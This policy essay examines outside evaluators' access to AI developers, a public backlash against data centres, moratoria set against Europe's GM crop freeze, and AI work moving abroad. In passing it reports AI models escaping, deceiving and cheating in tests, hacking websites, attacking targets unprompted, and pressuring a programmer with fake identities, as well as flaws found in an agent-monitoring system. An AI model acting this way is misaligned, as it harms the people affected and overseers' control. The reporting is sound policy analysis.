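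Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power) and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Many safety researchers would share that concern, but it could justify very large redactions, because almost anything important about how a company does its research could help a competitor.

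Even so, METR found something that outsiders could not have discovered for themselves. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, though it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's main indicators and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

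In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR investigated. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result would have helped measure whether the company's spending matched its public concern about safety.

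Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views, and an evaluator who was too friendly to a company would be easier to spot. Cotra works at METR, whose November assessment falls well short of this standard. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report. He also wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

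Mowshowitz is probably right that a heavily redacted assessment is better than none, provided the evaluator is willing to criticise the company. METR showed that willingness in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and publicly said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

METR also spent three weeks inside OpenAI with Redwood Research and found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny. Nobody could have found these weaknesses by testing a public chatbot. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

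### What governments can see

Government testers mostly examine models shortly before release, and they need the companies' consent. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies for a month of early access to their most advanced models. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

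A month is long enough for the government to run tests it has already prepared. But METR spent more than twice as long on one question about one company, and the order gives the government no access to internal records.

The European Commission has stronger legal powers, but it too has had to negotiate for access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, a model launched in April. The Commission could not fine developers until August, so its next negotiation may go faster.

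### How a backlash could widen access

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the best evidence that political pressure can bring in outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026, making voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. These incidents probably mattered more than the protests over data centres, but the companies were also thinking about public opinion. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

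In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can keep this promise by signing a contract. The companies' minimum internal standards for technical controls are not due until 31 January. An auditor hired on time may therefore spend its first month with no agreed standard to check the company against, and after that may only be checking whether the company follows its own rules.

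Cotra has a more basic objection to talk of auditing, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its procedures without learning whether the procedures work. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do, until there is enough evidence to write proper standards.

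The auditors' independence also matters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose than METR from annoying Anthropic, because it has partnered with the company since December 2025 to help businesses use Anthropic's models.

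Lack of staff is a weaker excuse for shallow audits than it might seem. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Two assessments of that size a year at each of the six companies would take about 330 person-weeks, or roughly seven full-time people. Even ten times as much work would need only about 70 people, although few people have the necessary experience.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI provide for more outside scrutiny, at least on paper. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand technical access, including source code. Developers can show that they comply by following a 2025 code of practice. The code expects makers of the most capable models to have qualified outsiders evaluate those models, and to give some evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

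However, a company can skip the outside evaluation if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none, or if its model is similar to one already judged safe. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company. The Commission's powers therefore matter more than the code, because a company cannot opt out of them, but they will lead to real scrutiny only if the Commission uses them before something goes wrong.

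Customers and insurers could also demand outside tests. A bank could refuse to buy a model that no independent group had examined, and an insurer could charge its developer more. This is mostly a prediction. Both would care mainly about the product in use, so they would probably do little to get evaluators access to developers' internal records. Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from the policies they sell to companies.

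AI companies facing public criticism have their own reasons to invite evaluators in. In a September essay responding to public concern about runaway AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman also said he supported the idea. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so outside credibility would clearly have been useful to it. But METR had started work a month before the essay appeared, so the September surge of concern can't explain METR's involvement.

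### How a backlash could narrow access

A company that gives outside evaluators access helps create evidence that others may use against it. For example, a lawyer might use METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports to try to show that the company had misled people. As public hostility grows, prosecutors and regulators have more to gain from using such findings, and a company's lawyers may advise it to produce fewer.

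An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, provides an early test. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation began in the summer of 2026 and that its targets included METR, an evaluator, by the end of September. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) explains that such demands help the government gather evidence for possible lawsuits, and that other AI organisations would receive them later. Also on 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

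Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). It had also told them that its views on safety could provoke "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Curi thinks the demands for testimony appear to confirm that warning. This seems premature, because OpenAI had received the same kind of subpoena and people at other companies had been told to testify.

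So far there is no documented case of the FTC investigation reducing an evaluator's access. The day after the agency sent its demands, Anthropic announced that METR staff would have "employee-like access". METR stayed until the end of October and then published its criticism. Anthropic gave the risk of helping competitors as its reason for the redactions and did not mention lawsuits. Nobody has publicly linked the cancelled check on computing power to the FTC either.

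This evidence covers only a few weeks at a company that had already promised to open up. More cautious companies may have decided against inviting evaluators, and that would be very hard to see from outside.

Lawyers for AI companies might limit what outside evaluators put in writing, as lawyers have done in cybersecurity. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. Lawyers often hired the outside investigators themselves so that the findings would count as confidential legal advice. Some told investigators not to write a final report, or not to recommend improvements in writing. Under similar restrictions, an AI evaluator might see a great deal but leave almost nothing others could learn from. Subpoenas such as the one Mowshowitz recommends could encourage this, even if they first uncovered useful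 documents.

Fear of leaks could also lead companies to restrict access. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that the evaluator METR used to run publicly available models, and in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. A company could cite such incidents as a reason not to share its records. Or it could have evaluators work at its offices, as Anthropic did, which reduces the risk while still giving them access.

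Political attacks on evaluators' independence give companies another excuse to exclude them. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. It also said that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR was right to disclose this, but critics can quote the disclosure to question its independence.

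METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, much as the 26 maize scientists feared losing the companies' cooperation. Its experience since May suggests that Anthropic, at least, tolerates criticism, but a company in worse political trouble might not.

### What legal protection would change

Many AI companies' terms of use forbid people to attack a model's safeguards, which safety testers often have to do. The company could close a tester's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues in March 2024, asked companies to promise not to take either step against people who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice similarly agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long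 as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service.

A law protecting outside researchers from punishment would help most with public AI products, because researchers can already use these and mainly lack that protection. It would not require a company to show anyone an unreleased model or its internal records. In Europe, the Commission has a right of access to these, while in the United States access still depends mostly on voluntary agreements.

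A promise by developers also would not stop the FTC from demanding an evaluator's files. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit how regulators and courts can use the findings. A 2005 law already gives American hospitals similar protection. The safety analyses they send to specialised organisations are mostly confidential and inadmissible in court, but injured patients can still use their own medical records. An equivalent law for AI could protect the evaluator's analysis while still letting investigators obtain the company's original documents.

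This would give companies less reason to keep evaluators out, but it could also help them hide unfavorable findings. One solution would be to protect an analysis in court only if the company had let the evaluator publish its main conclusions.

A law would also have to settle who is responsible when a test harms someone uninvolved. Bot Mutiny describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which, according to Anthropic, a version of Mythos created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. A university group that ran the same test without a government's legal support could face a ruinous lawsuit if the code did damage. To protect such groups without excusing carelessness, the law would have to define the precautions a tester must take, such as keeping the model off the open internet.

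## Could opposition freeze AI development, and would that help safety research?

Stopping GM approvals in Europe took more than public hostility. Campaigners also had frightening news to cite, sympathetic ministers, supermarkets willing to drop the products, and a voting rule that let a minority of governments hold up approvals for the rest. AI's opponents now have some of these advantages, but they have used them mainly against data centres.

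### How protest became a moratorium

Mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep frightened Europeans and made it easier to see GM food as another case of people interfering with nature while officials promised that all was well. Neither had much to do with GM crops, since mad cow disease spread through cattle feed and Dolly, whom Scottish scientists announced in February 1997, was a clone. Press coverage of GM food increased and became more hostile.

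The protests were often tiny, and no anti-GM march in the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people. One group got attention by taking over Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes. Campaigners did not need large crowds because Green politicians who shared their aims were in government in several countries.

The voting rule was probably the most important condition, because it let ministers freeze the technology just by withholding their approval. Several governments also banned crops that the EU had already approved. The differing national rules were so awkward for seed companies that they came to support common European rules, even strict ones.

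American AI developers need no such approval. If Congress does nothing, they can keep training and selling models. Building a data centre does require permits, however, which officials can delay or refuse. This is probably a large part of why the American backlash has delayed many data centres but hardly affected the models.

### A forecast from 2023, three years later

The 2023 Existential Risk Alliance study of the GM protests examined whether similar protests could lead the United States to pause AI development on its own within about five years. Its author spent 70 to 80 hours on the GM literature and another ten reading about social movements, and surveyed six expert historians. The author had taken part in AI protests and was less confident about the lessons for AI than about the GM history.

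The study concluded that a pause was possible but would be hard to achieve. The main obstacle was that no party in power wanted one, even though 61% to 69% of Americans in YouGov polls that year favoured a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development.

This part of the study is the most out of date. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in Congress, proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a temporary pause on the most advanced AI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, and that Sanders had attended a conference on the issue alongside Republicans such as Steve Bannon. But most of the American politicians who want a national pause are in opposition, whereas Europe's Greens held ministries.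 Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

The study did not predict that AI companies would ask for a slowdown themselves. On 12 September, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Seed companies never did anything similar. But the AI industry is divided. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who both think each company should set its own pace.

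In July 2026 AI had its own frightening news when OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident in which two of its models had escaped. Days later a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). An AI company will find it harder to dismiss an escape by its own models than seed companies found it to dismiss a cloned sheep, which was not their product.

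Nobody has played the role in AI that supermarkets played in the GM controversy. The study gave three reasons why this was unlikely: developers weren't chasing quick profits, AI had too many uses to boycott, and many products were free. Developers now depend much more on sales, but the other two reasons still apply. Local officials may have more leverage than shops, since they can stop a data centre by refusing a permit, even if residents would never have been its customers.

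The study also argued that strict rules were unlikely to spread between American states as they had between European countries, because a company could move from California to Texas. This is still a good argument about state limits on training models. It looks weaker for data centres, because pauses have spread across the country, though so far mostly in cities and counties.

### Which data centres are frozen?

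When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres in March 2026, more than 100 local communities already had moratoria and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). State legislators had also become less eager to attract data centres. The share of data centre bills offering new or larger incentives had fallen from 32% to 11% (Bernard, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, 2026).

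New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on 14 July. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts. It does not affect local permits, or projects whose state applications were already complete (MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*). In June, state lawmakers had passed a stricter bill that covers new data centres above 20 megawatts, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In early December the bill was on its way to Hochul, and campaigners were urging her to sign it (Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

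The industry feared that New York would embolden other states (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). Legislators in Virginia did propose moratoriums in October (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*). But other governors have been cautious. In December, Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, backed tighter regulation while environmental justice groups pressed for a moratorium (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

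The national bill would stop construction until the country had safeguards to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers, and protect electricity customers and the environment. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without such safeguards. In June, the House version had nine co-sponsors, and the senior Democrat on the House energy committee called for a national moratorium, but Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass. Cappelletti says the superintelligence bill is also unlikely to pass. If Congress hasn't passed the bills by January, they will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

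Today's restrictions are much weaker than the European moratorium on GM crops, because a company that cannot build in one place can usually build in another. However, the European ministers also meant their suspension to be temporary, and it lasted about five years.

### Four kinds of freeze

A freeze on AI could mean several things, with very different effects on research:

| Freeze on | Nearest example | Computing power for safety research | New models to study |
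|---|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | New York's order | Scarcer over time | Still arrive, perhaps more slowly |
| Training larger models | The pause in the superintelligence bill | More plentiful at first | None |
| Releasing products | The same bill's approval requirement | Little change | Only inside companies |
| Particular uses | Vermont's ban on police facial recognition | Little change | Still arrive |

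A freeze on new data centres would work slowly, because existing ones would keep running. As computing power became scarce, a developer would have to divide it between customers, safety experiments and training new models. The safety experiments bring in no revenue, so the developer would probably cut them first. University groups and non-profits that rent computing power would pay more for it. Developers could still improve their models by finding better methods, so safety research might well slow down more than AI development.

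A freeze on training would free up the chips that would have trained the next model. Developers could lend some of them to safety researchers, though they might prefer to use them to serve more customers. Researchers would also have longer to study one generation of models before the next arrived.

A freeze on releases would most resemble the GM moratorium, but it would probably work differently. A seed company had little use for a crop it could not sell, whereas an AI company can use an unreleased model to write code and do research. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. The company could therefore keep improving its models while outsiders studied older ones. Such a freeze may already have happened. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, mentions in passing that the American government had Anthropic's Fable 5 withdrawn in June. This is weak evidence,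 and any interruption was short, since Vonk was using Fable 5.1 by September.

A ban on a particular use, such as facial recognition by the police, would matter least, because developers would lose little revenue and researchers could still study the models.

### Would a freeze give safety research time to catch up?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent advocate of slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for slowing progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He wants progress to continue and thinks it will still seem fast.

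He had opposed the pause that many researchers called for in 2023. Ball (2026) summarises his reasons in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. The models of that time could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

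How much time a freeze gains for safety research depends on how it affects the speed of both AI development and safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that developers are two years from building a system nobody can control, and that safety researchers need four years to learn how to control it. A two-year freeze would give researchers just enough time if development stopped completely and research continued at full speed. More generally, the time gained is the length of the freeze multiplied by the difference between the speed of safety research and the speed of AI development, each measured as a fraction of its normal speed.

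| What happens in a two-year freeze | Speed of safety research | Speed of AI development | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works as intended | 100% | 0% | 2 years |
| Research loses half its capacity | 50% | 0% | 1 year |
| Development also continues at half speed | 50% | 50% | None |
| Research suffers more than development | 25% | 50% | 6 months lost |

The calculation assumes that both return to their normal pace afterwards. If companies spent the freeze stockpiling chips and ideas, they would advance faster when it ended and use up some of the time gained.

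Safety researchers could easily fill a freeze of a year or two with useful work on existing models. These models deceive people and cheat on tests, and researchers are far from understanding why or knowing how to stop them. Opponents of a freeze can argue that safety research needs up-to-date models, and Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports them. If researchers learned little about today's models from experiments on those of 2023, they may learn little about the next generation from experiments on today's. This objection is stronger against a freeze of ten years.

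Another argument is that work would continue out of sight. A ban on training would be hard to enforce if only the developer knew what its computers were doing. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies. That would work only if the evaluators could see everything and report what they found, but Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei also warned that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". One reader replied that predicting whether countries could enforce a slowdown is about as hard as predicting whether anyone can avoid misaligned AI. By September, Amodei was proposing to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments despite the difficulty.

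Lost revenue could also cut safety budgets. During a training freeze, developers could keep selling their existing models, but they would lose investors who had paid for future growth, and customers might leave for any rival that escaped the freeze. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepts that safety measures have "significant costs" but thinks that slowing down is worth it.

Zuckerberg objects for a different reason, saying that companies already have the incentive and the ability to train models safely at whatever pace that requires, and that they would face "significant liability" for any harm. If he is right, a coordinated freeze is unnecessary. But Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did too, which suggests that competition is making them go faster than they would like. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum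 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) similarly reports that no company feels able to slow down alone. The letter that employees of these companies signed in July asked for "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), not an immediate stop.

Some people who work on safety would accept a much harsher freeze. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, endorsed the superintelligence bill, even though it would stop his employer from developing more advanced models. At least some safety researchers therefore value the extra time more than access to newer models, though a few signatures are not enough to establish what the field thinks.

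A coordinated slowdown in training, checked by outsiders, seems the kind of freeze most likely to help safety research. The backlash has so far produced limits on construction, which are a clumsy substitute. These limits may slow AI development a little, but they give nobody the right to inspect a model and could leave safety researchers short of computing power.

### Would safety research shrink even if it stayed legal?

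GM field trials collapsed while they were still legal because most of them were steps towards a sale. Some AI safety work also depends on plans to release a product. Developers test a model and build safeguards for it because they want to release it, and they would have less reason to do so if releases stopped. Research funded by philanthropists would probably continue, because its funding doesn't depend on a release.

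The effect of a freeze on company-funded safety research would depend largely on what could end it. No experiment could end Europe's GM crop freeze in 1999, because ministers were waiting for a new directive, so even a seed company with excellent safety data had to wait. The national data centre bill would have the same problem. Developers can't meet its conditions on wages and electricity prices by doing better research, and Congress would have to agree that the country had met them.

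Once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules, the superintelligence bill would require developers to submit plans before building an advanced model and obtain approval before releasing it. If approval required convincing evidence of safety, developers would have a strong commercial reason to pay for safety research. The danger is the period before the rules exist, when developers could not apply for approval. European governments took about five years to get through the equivalent stage with GM crops.

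An approval system would also make AI more vulnerable to a later freeze. A hostile government could leave applications unanswered, as European ministers did, and companies might then stop funding the research they had been doing to win approval. This is a reason to keep funding safety research with public and philanthropic money too, so that less of it depends on approval.

### How to write a research exemption

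New York's order already exempts facilities used primarily for research or education, including certain academic ones (DLA Piper, 2026). According to MeriTalk, the exemption covers Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York researchers shared computing power.

This protects a university that runs its own machines. It does little for an evaluator that rents computing power in a commercial data centre, or for a company's safety team whose experiments run alongside customers' requests, because those buildings are used mainly for commercial work. To help them, a moratorium would have to exempt safety research itself rather than the buildings where it is done. It could, for example, let a company expand a data centre if it reserved the extra capacity for outside safety researchers.

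A pause on training would need more careful wording. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* lists no exemption for research. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or modifying their own functions. Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive people, to test whether their methods would catch it. Without an exemption, this might be a crime, and the bill's penalties run up to 20 years in prison.

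The definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and the new agency would supervise the destruction of any such system. If officials decided that today's best models met this definition, they could destroy the models that researchers most need to study. An exemption should therefore let researchers keep secured copies.

Exempting anything called "AI safety research" would be too generous, however. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so a developer could easily describe an ordinary training run as alignment work. A better exemption would specifically allow researchers to test, examine and retrain existing models, including dangerous ones, on secured computers and within a limit on computing power. An independent body would have to approve anything larger, and nobody could sell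 the resulting model.

Safety research would need funding as well as an exemption from any pause. Switzerland exempted research from its moratorium on GM crops and also paid for the protected site where scientists still run trials. A legislature that paused AI training could similarly fund safety research in the same law and require developers to lend researchers some of the chips the pause left idle.

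## Would AI development move to other countries?

A national freeze on AI would stop work in only one country. Developers could move their work abroad, as some seed companies did, or foreign rivals could overtake them even if they stayed.

### What left Europe and what stayed

In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its GM crop division from Limburgerhof to Raleigh, North Carolina. It blamed a "lack of acceptance for this technology" among European consumers, farmers and politicians. According to DW's *Giving in?* (2012), BASF had spent 13 years seeking EU approval for Amflora, a potato that makes starch for industry, and had needed constant guards at its test sites in Germany.

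BASF kept some GM plant development in Europe, although DW also reported that it was ending all of it there. The company's press release, reprinted in GM Watch's *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012), describes a plan to transfer 123 jobs, mainly to Raleigh, and cut another 78. BASF stopped developing potatoes and wheat meant only for European farmers, but it strengthened its laboratories in Berlin and Ghent, where it valued the local universities. Europe had a net loss of about 140 jobs, in a division that employed about 840 people worldwide.

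Four years later, BASF cut about half of its 700 remaining jobs in plant biotechnology research, 180 of them in Europe and 140 in North America (BASF 2016). The company said it was dropping projects with "extremely high technical challenges". So BASF still had at least 180 of these jobs in Europe years after it had supposedly left, and it cut jobs in North America even though the public there was friendlier to GM crops.

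In July 2003, after activists wrecked a maize field belonging to the French firm Biogemma, its chief executive said that the company would have to move its experiments abroad, notably to the United States, unless it could work "in decent conditions" (GM Watch's *New blow to Government on GM/More GM Fields Are Destroyed In France*). He also complained that courts had not upheld severe sentences for earlier attacks. The threat was partly a way to press the government to punish vandals, so it is weak evidence that the company was about to leave.

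GM farming meanwhile spread through North and South America. China's government began a multibillion-dollar GM crop research programme in 2008, and a Chinese state company bought Syngenta in 2017. Yet for years China did not let its farmers grow GM maize or soy commercially, partly because many Chinese people also distrusted GM food.

BakeryandSnacks' *Food biotech companies leave Europe* reports that the European Commission's 2003 study predicted the EU might end up only importing and processing GM products, which is roughly what happened. Tagliabue's *The EU legislation on "GMOs" between nonsense and protectionism*, which is scathing about European policy, quotes a 2014 report's figure that imported GM products met more than 70% of the EU's need for animal protein feed. The EU's own farmers grew hardly any GM crops. After Romania had to stop growing GM soy, the EU was buying it from farmers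 in Brazil, Argentina and the United States.

Europe still had influence as a customer. For years Argentina generally held back new GM crops until the EU had accepted them, so its exporters would not lose European buyers. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat after North American farmers worried that Europe and Japan would refuse it. Zambia's government turned down GM maize as food aid in 2002, citing health risks and fearing for its exports to Europe.

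That influence had limits. Argentina, Canada and the United States challenged the EU's delays at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006. According to Tagliabue, the EU then authorised quite a few more GM imports but kept obstructing cultivation.

### Would data centres move?

Companies choose sites for data centres largely by how soon they can switch on the chips. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of that value, which was more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost. They estimated that a typical large project took 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany.

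The United States came second in their ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates. If its projects took a year longer, it would fall to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. New York's pause on permits can also last a year, but a developer blocked there can go to Texas. The ranking also makes the damage look worse than it is, because the leading countries are so close together that a 5.5% loss can reorder them. The researchers call the model's conclusions tentative.

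Moving AI development to the Gulf would also have problems. In 2023 the Gulf states together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity, less than a fifth of the American total. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a long war would push the Emirates down to sixth place.

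In 2025 the United States had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing power, and the EU had less than 5%. Those figures predate most of the local moratoria, so they can't show whether opposition is now causing projects to move abroad.

### Would companies and their researchers move?

A developer would find it much harder to move its headquarters abroad than to build its next data centre there. Its researchers would need visas, and they would have to be persuaded to move their families. BASF was moving closer to its customers, whereas an American AI company that moved abroad would leave many of its customers and investors behind.

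A developer that left the United States would also lose legal advantages. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters or parents (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). An American developer can therefore build in Singapore more easily than a developer that has moved there.

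A partial move like BASF's seems more likely. A company could keep its American headquarters and hire its next few hundred researchers in London or Toronto. So far, though, American companies have mostly responded to opposition by looking for other sites in the United States and funding election campaigns.

### Could another country take the lead?

The United States could also lose its lead without any companies leaving, if Chinese developers improved faster. Their main handicap is a shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls have made worse.

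*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

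The estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about 12% of the figure for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's share of the world's advanced AI computing clusters at 14% in 2025, nearly a fifth of the American share. But China will struggle to catch up while it makes so few chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. One bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory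 in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei has already shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes how this could help China narrow the gap in AI, but the extra power is of little use without chips that can use it.

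Chinese developers are surprisingly close behind American ones, given how few chips they have. Chan testified to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that the lag was "several months or more". *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that it could reach nine months. Chinese developers have made up for some of the shortage of chips by renting American ones in other countries and by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

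American officials are now trying to stop both. BIS (2026), the agency that runs export controls, says the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. If the Chinese lag grows in 2027, that would suggest these workarounds had been offsetting much of the effect of the chip shortage.

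### What would relocation mean for safety research?

An American data centre in Finland would probably change little for safety researchers. They could still work with the developer's staff in San Francisco, and American regulators could still demand the developer's documents. The main loss would be physical access to the computers. If governments ever agreed to limit the training of large models, inspectors would need to visit the data centre, and Finland would decide whether to let them in. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can inspect and negotiate with a company more easily once the company has sunk money into buildings on its territory.

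If a developer moved its headquarters and researchers abroad, the loss would be greater. American regulators would have less power to compel its executives to testify, and evaluators who had gained access through political pressure in Washington might have to negotiate it again in a country whose government cared less. This is an inference, since no frontier developer has moved abroad. A move to Britain, which already has a capable testing institute, could help evaluators.

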